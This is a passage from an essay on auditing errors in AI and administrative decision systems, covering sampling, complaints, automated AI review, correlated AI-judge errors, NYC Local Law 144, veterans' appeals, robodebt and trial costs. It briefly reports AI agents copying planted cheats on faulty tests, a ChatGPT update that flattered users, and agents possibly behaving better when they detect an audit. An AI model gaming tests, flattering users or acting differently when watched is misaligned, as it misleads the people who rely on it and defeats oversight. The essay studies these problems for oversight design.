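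It isn't clear how far this applies to ordinary errors. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Most of the agents ran on the same OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. When the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Still, if the shop's assistants could read each other's past decisions, an auditor would be wise to test them as a team.

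Companies can share errors too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants its language model ranked highest. With 20 firms choosing models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of those applicants presumably deserved their rejections, since a weak candidate should do badly everywhere. But an audit of one firm couldn't reveal the pattern, because each firm rejected three quarters of its applicants, as its rules required.

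### New York's law on hiring algorithms

New York City has tried to oversee AI largely through complaints. Under Local Law 144, employers that use certain automated tools to screen job candidates must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify the candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023.

By June 2025 the department had received two complaints, according to RiskTemplate's employer guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Few applicants know enough to complain. The journalist Hilke Schellmann told Columbia News Service (*City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024) that job-seekers are rejected or hear nothing, and never learn why.

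People who did want to complain had trouble reaching the right office. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement ineffective in a published review. Auditors made test calls to 311, the city's general hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

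The department had also reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company had posted the results, so they don't show that any hiring tool discriminated. But the comparison shows that a more careful second review can find many times more problems in the same documents.

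Neither review covered companies that had published nothing. *Applied and Filtered* cites a 2024 study of 391 employers in which only 5% had posted an audit. Some of the others may not have needed one, because the law covers only tools that replace human judgement or weigh heavily in the decision. Audits can also miss small groups, because the city's rules let an auditor leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. This would exclude a group the size of the gift-card customers.

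The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to look for them. Two complaints are far too few to support the first claim. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why complaints were so rare.

The department's approach seems to have changed since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, a new Research and Analytics Division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The department has also proposed rules for AI chatbots.

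Additional complaints wouldn't necessarily come from the people affected by the most errors. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), a study of New York's complaint system, explains that the number of complaints reflects people's capacity to file them, which rises with income, access to the right language and trust in government.

### AI review of every record

An AI reviewer that checked all 10 million refunds wouldn't depend on anyone complaining or on the luck of a sample. But errors are rare, so even a good reviewer produces mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 80% of underpayments and wrongly flags 1% of correct refunds. It would flag 40,000 of the 50,000 real errors, along with 99,500 refunds that were correct. The share of flags that are real depends on the error rate:

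share of flags that are real = (error rate × catch rate) ÷ [(error rate × catch rate) + (1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate]

For the shop this comes to 29%. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.4% before half of the flags were real.

Flags are even less reliable for rarer harms. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of Claude conversations. If a reviewer with the same accuracy checked 100 million conversations a day, it would correctly flag about 61,000 and wrongly flag about a million, so only about 6% of its flags would be correct.

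The shop could try to work out its error rate from the flags by subtracting the false alarms it expects:

error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate) = (1.395% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%) = 0.5%

A small mistake in the false-alarm rate causes a large one in this estimate. If the shop thought the rate was 0.9% when it was really 1%, it would estimate its error rate at 0.63%, a quarter too high. People would have to check almost 40,000 correct refunds to know the false-alarm rate that precisely. A random sample of the same size would measure the error rate more precisely without an AI reviewer.

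Full review is much more useful for locating errors than for counting them. The reviewer would flag 16.8% of refunds to gift-card customers and 1.2% of the rest, so the problem would be obvious even though most flags were false. This assumes the reviewer is as good at spotting errors for gift-card customers as for anyone else.

### Shared blind spots

That assumption is doubtful because AI systems tend to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. A model acting as judge therefore overrated weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same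 answer.

Newer models have the same weakness. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used trusted labels to check how often AI judges picked the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset, but their average was 71% on another dataset, about safety.

The correlation between the three judges' errors on the first dataset was 0.56. Two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong in about 0.6% of cases if their errors were independent, but in nearly 5% with this correlation. A second judge would therefore catch only about two fifths of the first one's mistakes. By the formula for clustered checks, the three judges were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

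Adding weaker models to a panel of AI judges made the judges' errors less alike but didn't produce the most accurate verdicts. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five smaller open-weight ones, which raised the number of effectively independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok achieved without the other judges.

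Using a different kind of software may not catch the errors that automated review misses. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, a model designed for making decisions. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. Some of these may not have been errors, since the human raters who supplied the correct answers sometimes disagreed.

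None of these studies gives a realistic false-alarm rate for the shop, because choosing the better of two responses is a different task from finding one bad refund in 200. Clearly defined errors should be easier to catch. The reviewer that approved only 1 of Vaid's 172 cheats ran the same model as the agents it was checking, so shared training didn't prevent it from recognising obvious violations. Those cheats are similar to a refund that breaks a written policy, but probably not to a reply that subtly encourages a delusion.

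People therefore need to check some of the reviewer's verdicts, including refunds it didn't flag. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) studies a similar problem in materials science and machine learning, where researchers use a cheap model to predict the results of expensive tests. Ma and Zhao prove that a procedure that treats the model's predictions as real measurements can confirm a wrong answer with complete confidence. A shop that measured its reviewer's accuracy with a second AI system from the same family would run a similar risk.

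Ma and Zhao also show that random checks can understate errors when a system picks its outputs by score. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 draft replies and sends the one its reviewer rates highest. If the reviewer badly overrates 1 draft in 1,000, a random check of drafts would make the problem look negligible. But a set of 100 has almost a 10% chance of containing an overrated draft, and the chatbot may well send that one. The auditor should check the replies that users receive.

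### The privacy cost of looking at everything

Checking every record means that a machine reads everyone's conversations and people read the ones it flags. At the shop, staff would open 99,500 correct refunds a month, while a typical random sample would require them to open 2,000 refunds in total. Most customers wouldn't mind a stranger reading about a returned coat. But a chatbot company that reviewed 100 million conversations a day with the same accuracy would pass about a million harmless ones to its staff, many of them probably about illness, grief or other private troubles.

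In September 2026 two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, alleging that it misled them about privacy and that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The unproven allegations concern human reviewers, but automated review can lead to the same complaint because a person has to settle the doubtful cases.

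A company could reduce the intrusion by having the automated reviewer report only totals for each group or topic. Staff would then open conversations only where a group's total looked unusual. This would suit the gift-card problem, since the difference in flag rates is enough to prompt a closer look. It would work less well for someone in the middle of a crisis, because a total can't help that person.

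Random samples intrude on far fewer people, though the company still needs a lawful basis for reading them. Complaints intrude least because the user chooses what to send. That is an advantage in mental health, where users may stop being candid if they expect strangers to read their conversations.

### Comparing the methods on the same records

The table shows what each method would find if gift-card customers made up 1% of the total. It assumes that 1 error in 200 leads to a complaint, as in the original refund example, and that the AI reviewer has the accuracy described above.

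| Error rates | Gift-card errors in a sample of 2,000 | Gift-card complaints in a month | Refunds flagged by AI: gift-card / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% for everyone | 0.1 of 10 | 2.5 of 250 | 1.4% / 1.4% |
| 3% for gift cards, 0.3% for others | 0.6 of 6.5 | 15 of 164 | 3.4% / 1.2% |
| 20% for gift cards, 0.3% for others | 4 of 10 | 100 of 249 | 16.8% / 1.2% |
| As above, but the group never complains and the AI misses its errors | 4 of 10 | 0 of 149 | 0.8% / 1.2% |

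In the last row, complaints and AI review both make gift-card customers look safer than everyone else. Only the random sample reveals the problem, and only if people check it. In the second row, the sample is nearly useless, while complaints and AI review both identify the right group. Which method finds the most therefore depends on two numbers that companies rarely publish: how often harmed people complain, and how many errors the AI reviewer catches in the groups that the main system serves worst.

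A company with complete refund records could recalculate every refund for a past month, then check which underpaid customers had complained and which errors the AI reviewer had caught. Separate teams could also try to find the errors using samples, complaints, automated review or combinations of them, with equal staff hours and no access to the answers. The test should include months with different kinds of error, such as a one-day fault, a high error rate in a small group, and a low error rate across all customers. If the reviewer caught almost as large a share of errors among gift-card customers as among others, the case for full automated review would be strong. If it caught almost none of the gift-card errors, the company would need people to check random cases, however many AI judges it added.

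Chatbots would need a different trial, because no program can recalculate the right reply. Experts would have to judge a large random sample without knowing what the AI reviewer had decided, and the company would need users' permission to share the conversations with the experts.

DeVadoss proposes a narrower experiment on sampling alone. Researchers would audit a real software agent on secretly chosen tasks, using a program to check the results, and would sometimes leak hints about which tasks were being audited. If the agent did no better on the tasks it could tell were audited, secrecy would matter less than his simulations suggest.

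In a cheaper study, New York's department could audit a random selection of employers, including those that have published nothing, and ask the applicants they rejected whether they knew that software had screened them and whether they had thought of complaining. Comparing the violations found in the audits with the complaints the city received would show how much it misses by relying on complaints.

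## Whether finding errors leads to fewer errors

A company that finds an error can correct that one case or fix its cause. If the shop checked a random 5% of its refunds each month and repaid every underpaid customer it found, it would return about $30,000 of the $600,000, then underpay just as many people the next month. Even repaying everyone in bulk would not fix the assistant. Most of the good evidence on whether checking reduces errors comes from studies of human decisions, because there seems to be no comparable experiment on an AI system in everyday use.

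### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides disputes over disability pensions and other benefits. About 90 judges historically handled some 50,000 cases a year, and a veteran who loses can appeal to a federal court. In 1998 the Board set up a team of lawyers to check a random sample of draft decisions. When the team found a legal error, it sent the judge a memo, and the judge could correct the draft before the veteran received it. The program was meant to measure the Board's accuracy and to reduce the number of decisions that the court overturned or sent back.

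Chance determined which 5% to 10% of drafts the team read, so reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike in every other way. In *Quality review of mass adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) used this natural experiment to test the program on nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. Veterans appealed the reviewed decisions about as often as the others, and the court rejected about the same share of them. The estimates were precise and showed no appreciable effect.

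The reviewers clearly weren't looking for the problems the court objected to. The Board reported an accuracy rate of 91% to 95%, so the team found fault with fewer than one draft in ten. But when veterans appealed decisions the team had passed as error-free, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them, according to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from the Stanford institute where Ho works. Veterans tend to appeal the cases they expect to win, so three-quarters isn't an error rate for all decisions. Still, Ho told ACUS's *Symposium on Federal Agency Adjudication* (2020) that the Board's own reviewers had also found fairly high error rates in cases that nobody appealed.

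Ho and colleagues blame the program's two goals. The reviewers' findings also produced the accuracy score that the Board reported to Congress, and performance scores can affect an agency's funding. Stricter reviewers would have caught more errors but made the Board look worse. Over time, the reviewers' standard became much more lenient than the court's. Ho and colleagues conclude that the program's failure was "likely by design". In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues go further, saying that the Board used the program to placate Congress with an appearance of accuracy. David Ames, who worked on both studies and once ran the review office, told SIEPR that its talented lawyers had been producing "an essentially arbitrary number".

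The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, may have contributed to this unintentionally. GAO (2002) pointed out that the Board's score understated its accuracy because it counted mistakes, such as formatting errors, that would never lead the court to reject a decision. By 2005 the Board had stopped counting such errors, according to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2005). The change was reasonable, but it raised the score without improving any decisions.

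The experiment compares reviewed and unreviewed drafts by the same judges, so it could not detect whether the memos taught judges to write better decisions in general, which would have improved both groups of drafts. The court's later record gives little sign of such an improvement, though.

### The auditors return

In *VA Disability Benefits*, Curda (2023) told Congress what GAO found when it examined the program again. Reviewers counted only errors the Board considered "undebatable", and most of the team had to agree on each one. Judges could ignore the memos, and the Board didn't track whether they corrected anything. One official calculated the accuracy score for the whole Board, and nobody checked the work. The Board had lost the original error data for two of the four years GAO examined.

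In the 2022 financial year, reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts of one main type of decision, an accuracy rate of 91.9%. GAO estimated that the Board could have sent veterans up to 2,220 decisions of this type with errors. From 2019 to 2022, the court sent back all or part of more than 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed. About three-quarters of the recorded reasons for sending them back were that the Board hadn't adequately explained its findings. Board officials said that the standard for an adequate explanation is subjective, and that reducing the number of returned cases wasn't their goal.

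The Board also knew little about why its errors occurred. The most common error, sending a case back to the benefits office unnecessarily, made up 31% of those reviewers found, but the Board hadn't formally studied its causes. Another type, deciding issues outside the Board's authority, fell from about 20% of errors to 4% in a year. Officials didn't know why, so they couldn't deliberately repeat whatever had worked.

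The Board has since fixed some of these problems. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023, since updated) says that a second official now certifies the score and that judges must state whether they will correct each error. Most say they will. But in March 2025, GAO was still waiting for a plan to study the causes of common errors. The Board also rejected a recommendation to study how consistently its judges decide, arguing that forcing them to be consistent would threaten their independence. The court still returns about 80% of the decisions it reviews, according to CCK Law's *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*.

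### Peer review among food inspectors

Checking worked much better in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) describes a randomised trial with the county's food safety inspectors. For 16 weeks, half of them spent one day a week visiting restaurants and other food businesses with a colleague. The two inspectors scored health violations separately and then discussed their differences.

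The inspectors disagreed 60% of the time, even though they had seen the same kitchen. The department used these disagreements to identify confusing rules, write guidance and plan weekly training. Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that staff did alone. Peer review caused inspectors to record 17% to 19% more violations, and it appeared to make them more consistent with one another.

These figures measure what inspectors found, not whether kitchens became cleaner or fewer people fell ill. But overlooking a violation is an error, so the trial is good evidence that checking can improve people's decisions. Unlike the veterans' experiment, it also measured whether people did better work when nobody was checking.

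Inspectors became stricter when they discussed their disagreements with a colleague, and the county later made this peer review routine. It also introduced public ratings for restaurants, with much less success. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that the ratings had no appreciable effect on food poisoning after 18 months. Outside contractors had separately recorded unsafe practices in the kitchens, and comparing their records with the inspectors' suggested that inspectors had become more reluctant to record serious violations when their findings determined a restaurant's public rating.

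### Recurring errors at Social Security

The US Social Security Administration has about 1,500 judges who hear disability claims. The reasons for returning faulty decisions to them hardly changed, and by the early 2000s the agency had realized that the judges were learning little from the returns. Its appeals office began recording those reasons in detail. Staff mapped about 2,000 types of decision and gave numeric codes to 156 specific errors (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021, *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*).

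The office could then chart which errors were most common at each hearing office. If the same mistake appeared everywhere, an unclear policy might be the cause. If it came mainly from one judge, a team could examine that judge's past decisions and suggest training. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports that almost all the errors were inadvertent. Judges had developed shortcuts that usually, but not always, gave the right answer. The office responded with training and hundreds of changes to its procedure manual.

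The agency later built Insight, software that checks draft decisions for about 30 possible problems. It can flag, for example, a citation to a regulation that doesn't exist or a finding that someone can do a job their recorded disability rules out. Appeals staff have used it since 2017 and hearing offices since 2018. People still decide whether a flag is correct and what to do about it.

The evidence that all this reduced errors is fairly weak. Output per member of the appeals staff rose 71%, from 94 cases in the 2009 financial year to 161 in 2017, but output doesn't measure accuracy. Most of the rise also came before Insight, and the office had set productivity targets. The agency's internal studies associated Insight with better work, but Glaze and colleagues, who include the former senior appeals official Gerald Ray, acknowledge that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy have been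 limited. Nobody has published an effect size comparable to the one from King County.

### Random audits in Brazil

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they spent federal money. The auditors published their reports and passed them to prosecutors. The lottery sometimes picked the same place twice, so Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, could compare municipalities that had already been audited with others that were having their first audit.

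An earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8%. It also made later legal action, such as a prosecution, 20% more likely. Avis and colleagues estimate that the improvement came mostly from officials' fear of legal and other personal consequences, and less from voters' power to remove them. The 8% probably understates the effect of the whole program, since places without an earlier audit also knew that the lottery might pick them.

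Unlike corruption, most refund errors aren't deliberate, and fear of punishment can't prevent a mistake that nobody knows about. That fear could still persuade the shop's managers to look for mistakes, but the effect might be modest. An 8% reduction would save the shop's customers $48,000 a month and still leave them $552,000 short each month.

### Robodebt

Australia's robodebt scheme, which based welfare debts on averaged annual income, shows that an organisation can hear about an error repeatedly and keep making it. The errors were not small, with debts of roughly A$4,000 a person, but the government collected these debts through one simple rule that it could have changed at any time.

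People who disputed their debts could go to an administrative tribunal. In March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaged income couldn't by itself prove a debt. Other rulings against the method followed. The department accepted each ruling for the person concerned, but it didn't appeal and it kept averaging. An appeal might have produced a public ruling that applied to everyone. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so other people with the same kind of debt couldn't easily learn that someone had won.

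A court case could end the same way. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it and dropped the claim. Deanna Amato's case continued, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. It had stopped relying on averaging alone earlier that month, 32 months after Carney's first ruling.

In July 2023, a Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had raised doubts about averaging in 2014, before the scheme began, and that officials had misled the ombudsman who investigated it in 2017. In 2018 an outside law firm advised that the method was unlawful, but the department left the advice in draft and continued anyway. The government had counted the expected savings from the scheme in its budget, which gave officials a strong reason not to examine it closely. The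 Commission recommended publishing first-level tribunal decisions that raise important questions of law or policy.

The government agreed to refund about A$751 million that it had collected from some 381,000 people, and it cancelled the debts it hadn't yet collected. It paid another A$112 million to settle a class action, and in September 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million after the Commission uncovered new evidence.

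The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* warns that when an agency repeats the same mistake across many cases, individual appeals leave many errors undetected. Robodebt was worse because the tribunal had detected the cause of the errors. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue that agencies should have to evaluate automated systems instead of relying on a few determined claimants to expose the systems' faults. They cite a Michigan fraud detection system that accused nearly 40,000 people and was wrong 93% of the time.

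### The flattering ChatGPT update

OpenAI acted much faster when a ChatGPT update went wrong. On April 25, 2025, it released a new version of GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the new version praising terrible ideas and agreeing with almost anything they said. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 and restored an earlier version.

OpenAI then published an account of the causes. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had limited flattery. Before the launch, some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the results of the standard tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It promised to add one and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

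This was a quick response, but it isn't strong evidence that the error rate fell or stayed down. OpenAI's account didn't include the share of replies that were too flattering before or after the withdrawal. OpenAI could also fix the problem easily by returning to an earlier version, and it had little to gain from keeping a product that people were mocking.

The refund assistant has more in common with robodebt in this respect. Its errors save the shop $600,000 a month, and few customers complain. If an update had made the assistant overpay every customer by $12, the shop would probably have withdrawn the update within hours.

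### What separates the successes from the failures

Whether finding errors leads to fewer of them seems to depend most on who measures them, whether the findings explain the causes of the errors, what happens if the errors continue, and who can change the system.

| Case | Who found the errors | Causes identified? | Pressure to improve | Who could change the method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
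| Veterans' appeals | The Board's own lawyers | Rarely | Weak, since judges could ignore memos | Each judge separately | No appreciable effect |
| Food inspectors | Colleagues | Yes | Discussion and training | Inspectors and managers | 17% to 19% more violations found |
| Social Security | The agency's appeals office | Yes | Extra review and training | The agency, through policy and software | Better work reported, but no controlled estimate |
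| Brazilian audits | Federal auditors | Partly | Publicity and legal action | Local officials | 8% less corruption |
| Robodebt | A tribunal | Yes | Almost none until the court cases | The department | Method unchanged for 32 months |
| ChatGPT update | Users | Yes, by OpenAI | Public embarrassment | OpenAI | Withdrawal began within days |

The cases differ in too many other ways to show how much each condition contributes, but they suggest that independence is neither sufficient nor always necessary. The robodebt tribunal was independent, and the department still went on averaging incomes. King County's inspectors learned from colleagues in their own department, probably because they could admit to disagreements without lowering a public score. Independence seems to matter most when the people who count errors also have to make their employer look accurate.

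An agency can also measure errors for a hidden purpose. In the early 1980s, Social Security gave extra review to judges who often granted benefits. Critics saw this as an attempt to cut the number of people receiving benefits, and a political backlash and lawsuits helped end the program. In their report on quality assurance, Ho and colleagues recommend publishing anonymised data on the reviewed decisions so that outsiders can check an agency's score. The agency could then use experienced insiders as reviewers without asking the public to trust them.

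They also suggest a simple check on the reviewers. If a court rejects decisions that the reviewers approved as often as it rejects decisions they never saw, the agency should reconsider its standard. The shop could similarly have an outside auditor recalculate some of the refunds its own staff marked as correct.

Knowing the cause seems most useful when errors are accidental, as they mostly were at Social Security. Consequences for the organisation probably matter more when it benefits from its errors. Brazil's officials had reason to fear another audit, while the department behind robodebt expected to save money by continuing. A penalty large enough to offset the chance of not being caught could give the shop a reason to act, but the shop would still need to learn that gift cards or a faulty update caused the errors.

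In one way, AI systems should be easier to improve than human organisations. The veterans' Board had to persuade about 90 judges to change how they wrote, while the shop could correct a rule once and change every later refund. But correcting a language model can cause new errors elsewhere, as OpenAI's update did, so the shop would need to measure the error rate again.

### A trial with refund assistants

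A randomised trial could test these conditions on a deployed AI system, but it would need more than one shop, because a change to a shop's assistant would affect all its customers and leave no comparison group. For example, a software company might supply the assistant to 320 shops, each with its own instructions and refund rules. All the shops would repay customers for the errors they found. Researchers would toss a coin four times for each shop to decide how the rest of its oversight worked.

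| Condition | Half of the shops | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Outsiders calculate the error rate that managers see | The shop's own staff calculate it |
| Causes | Reports group errors by likely cause | Reports list errors one by one |
| Consequences | The shop pays a fee based on its error rate | The shop pays no fee |
| Power to change | The quality team can change the assistant's instructions within two days | The team must send a request to the software company |

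An outside party should separately measure the errors of every shop that pays a fee, and the fee should depend on that measurement. If shops measured their own errors, they could simply report fewer, and the trial could not separate the effect of the fee from the effect of independent measurement. The software company would also have to keep the underlying model the same for all shops during the trial.

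After six months, outside reviewers would check 2,000 randomly chosen refunds from each shop without knowing which conditions applied to that shop. They should use a definition of error that the researchers fixed in advance, and should also count wrongly refused refunds and overpayments, because a shop could reduce its underpayments by turning doubtful claims away.

Each condition would divide the shops into two groups of about 160. At an error rate of 0.5%, the reviewers would expect to find about 1,600 errors in each group. If the shops' true error rates were typically 50% above or below the average, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of about 19%, roughly the size of the King County effect. It would probably miss an 8% reduction like the one in Brazil. Measuring every shop's error rate beforehand would make the trial more sensitive.

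Some conditions may work only in combination. For instance, a report on causes is of little use to staff who can't change the assistant. About 20 shops would have all four conditions and about 20 would have none, so comparing these groups would reliably detect a reduction in errors only if it were about half or more. A software fix could easily achieve that. In the original refund example, giving second-language customers the same error rate as everyone else would cut total errors by 56%.

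Public agencies could run similar trials across regional offices. Ho and colleagues, in their article on due process, note that the US tax agency has already evaluated its telephone help line, including the machine assistance it added over time. If reports on causes reduced errors as much without a fee as with one, regulators could rely on the reports for many accidental errors. If only the fee reduced errors, telling companies about their errors would do little for customers unless the companies also had to pay.

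## How the cost of each design grows with volume

Having someone check every refund is the surest way to find every error, but it is expensive. If a check takes five minutes and the checker earns $40 an hour, each check costs about $3.33, and checking all 10 million refunds costs $33 million a month. The errors cost customers $600,000, so the shop would spend about $55 to find each $1 of loss. It would also need more than 5,000 full-time staff. Checking a random sample of 2,000 refunds would cost less than $7,000.

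If the shop's refunds grew tenfold, full review would cost $333 million a month and find $6 million in losses. The ratio is the same at any volume because each check costs $3.33 and the average refund is six cents short. Checking everything makes sense only where the expected loss per decision exceeds the cost of a check, as it might for decisions about insulin. With tenfold growth, the shop's sample would still cost less than $7,000, because a sample of the same size would be almost as precise.

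Use can also grow because more companies adopt AI. If ten times as many shops each ran their own assistant, a regulator would need ten times as many samples. Sampling is also poor value for small businesses. At a shop with 10,000 refunds a month and the same error rate, the errors would cost customers only $600, and a sample of 2,000 would cost 11 times that.

| Design | What the cost mostly depends on | Main bottleneck | Who pays | If one shop's refunds grow tenfold |
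|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of every decision | Decisions | Staff | The company | Cost rises tenfold |
| Class action | Distinct legal questions, then claimants | Certifying the class and reaching its members | Lawyers at first, then the settlement fund | Legal work hardly changes, payment costs rise |
| Bulk decisions by an agency | Distinct legal questions, then claims that need individual facts | Legal challenges and missing records | Taxpayers for the ruling, the company for repayment | One ruling can still cover everyone |
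| Penalties based on samples | Systems, and groups that need their own estimate | Independent reviewers | The regulator, or companies through fees | Cost hardly changes |
| Pooled reports | Reports and systems | Willingness to report, and data on who uses the system | The company, or the funder of an outside pool | More to read, but patterns appear sooner |
| Duties on the system | Systems, versions and groups | Frequent updates | The company | Cost hardly changes |
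| Automated review | Flags that need a human check | Staff to check the flags | The company | Cost rises about tenfold |

Pooled reports are the only design that clearly works better at higher volume. One test in the mortgage experiment needed 9,977 reports. The shop would take more than three years to collect that many, but with ten times as many complaints it could do so in four months.

The cost of testing a system before launch doesn't grow with use, but it does grow with the frequency of updates. The 31,200 checks that deVadoss's figures imply for 100 customer groups would cost the shop $104,000, and a stricter limit would cost more. If the shop updated the assistant every week and repeated all the tests each time, it would spend $5.4 million a year, not far below the $7.2 million that the errors cost customers.

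### What settlements and Medicare audits cost

Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a class action over Siri, its voice assistant, which allegedly recorded people after activating by mistake. Many of these recordings probably did little harm individually, so the case is fairly close to the errors considered here. ClaimDepot's *Apple Siri $95 Million Privacy Class Action Settlement* gives an estimated administration cost of $5,975,000. Levine's *Apple $95 Million Siri Privacy Settlement* reports that 2.19 million claimants received about $8 per device. If the estimate is right, administration cost about $2.73 per claimant. At that rate, handling 54,000 claims from the shop's customers would cost $147,000, which is reasonable for payments of $648,000.

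Lawyers were a much larger expense. Open Class Actions' *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri Secretly Recording You* puts their fees at up to $28.5 million, or 30% of the fund. A percentage fee grows with the settlement even if the legal work doesn't. Administration can also cost more than planned. To cover any overrun, the court order in *Lopez v. Apple Inc* sets aside payments that people don't cash within 120 days.

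Cheaper ways of contacting people tend to reach fewer of them. In the settlements studied for the FTC's *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), about 10% of people who were mailed a packet with a claim form made a claim, compared with 3% of those who were emailed, though other differences between the settlements may explain part of the gap. If a packet costs $1 and an email almost nothing, mailing packets to 600,000 underpaid customers would cost $600,000 and, at those rates, bring in 42,000 more claims than email, worth only $504,000 in total.

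Using company records to pay people avoids this problem. When the FTC mails checks to customers it already knows about, 67% of recipients cash them. When people have to apply, usually only 5% to 20% respond. The consumer group Public Citizen (2019) concluded that settlements should avoid claim forms wherever possible. But if there isn't enough money for meaningful payments, the FTC sends it to the US Treasury. If the shop had deleted its second-language customers' individual records, each customer would be due 36 cents, and the money would probably go to the Treasury instead.

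Measuring errors can be cheap at very high volume. Medicare processes more than a billion claims a year. According to CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Integrity Programs for Fiscal Year (FY) 2024* (2025), measuring error rates cost $90.1 million that year, or no more than nine cents per claim. The true figure is lower because the $90.1 million also covers other health programs.

Recovering the money costs more. Medicare's recovery auditors, who keep a percentage of what they find, recovered $382 million in the same year. CMS reports spending $129 million on them, or about 34 cents per dollar recovered. That spending may also cover another contractor, which recovered a further $282 million from insurers that should have paid first. If so, the cost was about 19 cents per dollar.

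An auditor on the same terms would earn about $4 for finding a $12 underpayment. But random checks find one underpayment in every 200 checks, so each would cost $667 to find. The auditor could profit only by finding a pattern in the records and recovering thousands of refunds at once. Percentage fees don't always attract auditors, even when the sums are large. Medicare has found no contractor willing to audit private insurers this way, partly because appeals can go on indefinitely.

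### Cheap AI review and expensive human checks

Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025 and $0.0004 less than 18 months later. At those prices, an AI review of the shop's 10 million refunds would have cost $3 million in early 2025 and would now cost $4,000.

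The $4,000 is only a rough guide, because checking a refund is different from answering a multiple-choice science question. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) bases the trend on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.23-fold a year on another. Roodman and Bye also find that the decline slows with time. The price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but two years later the rate is 4.7-fold a year.

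This matters little for the shop, because people still have to check the flags. The reviewer described earlier, with its 1% false-alarm rate, would produce 139,500 flags a month. Checking them at $3.33 each would cost $465,000, more than a hundred times the cost of the AI. Another 13-fold fall in AI prices would save less than $4,000. If refunds grew tenfold, the human checks would cost $4.65 million.

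The review would return $480,000 to customers at a total cost of about $469,000. If the false-alarm rate rose slightly above 1%, the review would cost more than it returned, at any volume. At a rate of 0.1%, the total cost would fall to about $170,000. The shop would therefore gain far more from a more accurate reviewer than from a cheaper one.

The shop could also skip the human checks and pay everyone the reviewer flagged, but it would then pay $1.2 million to customers it hadn't underpaid. Paying without checking saves money only if fewer than about 28% of flags are false, because a check costs 28% of a $12 refund.

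### When withdrawing an AI system costs more than its errors

Oversight can also lead a company or regulator to withdraw a system that is better than its replacement. DeVadoss shows how the choice of measure can cause this. Suppose a regulator counts failures but ignores the cost of the fallback that replaces the AI system. If the fallback fails less often, withdrawal always looks like an improvement, even if the fallback is ruinously expensive. Once costs count, withdrawal is worthwhile only if:

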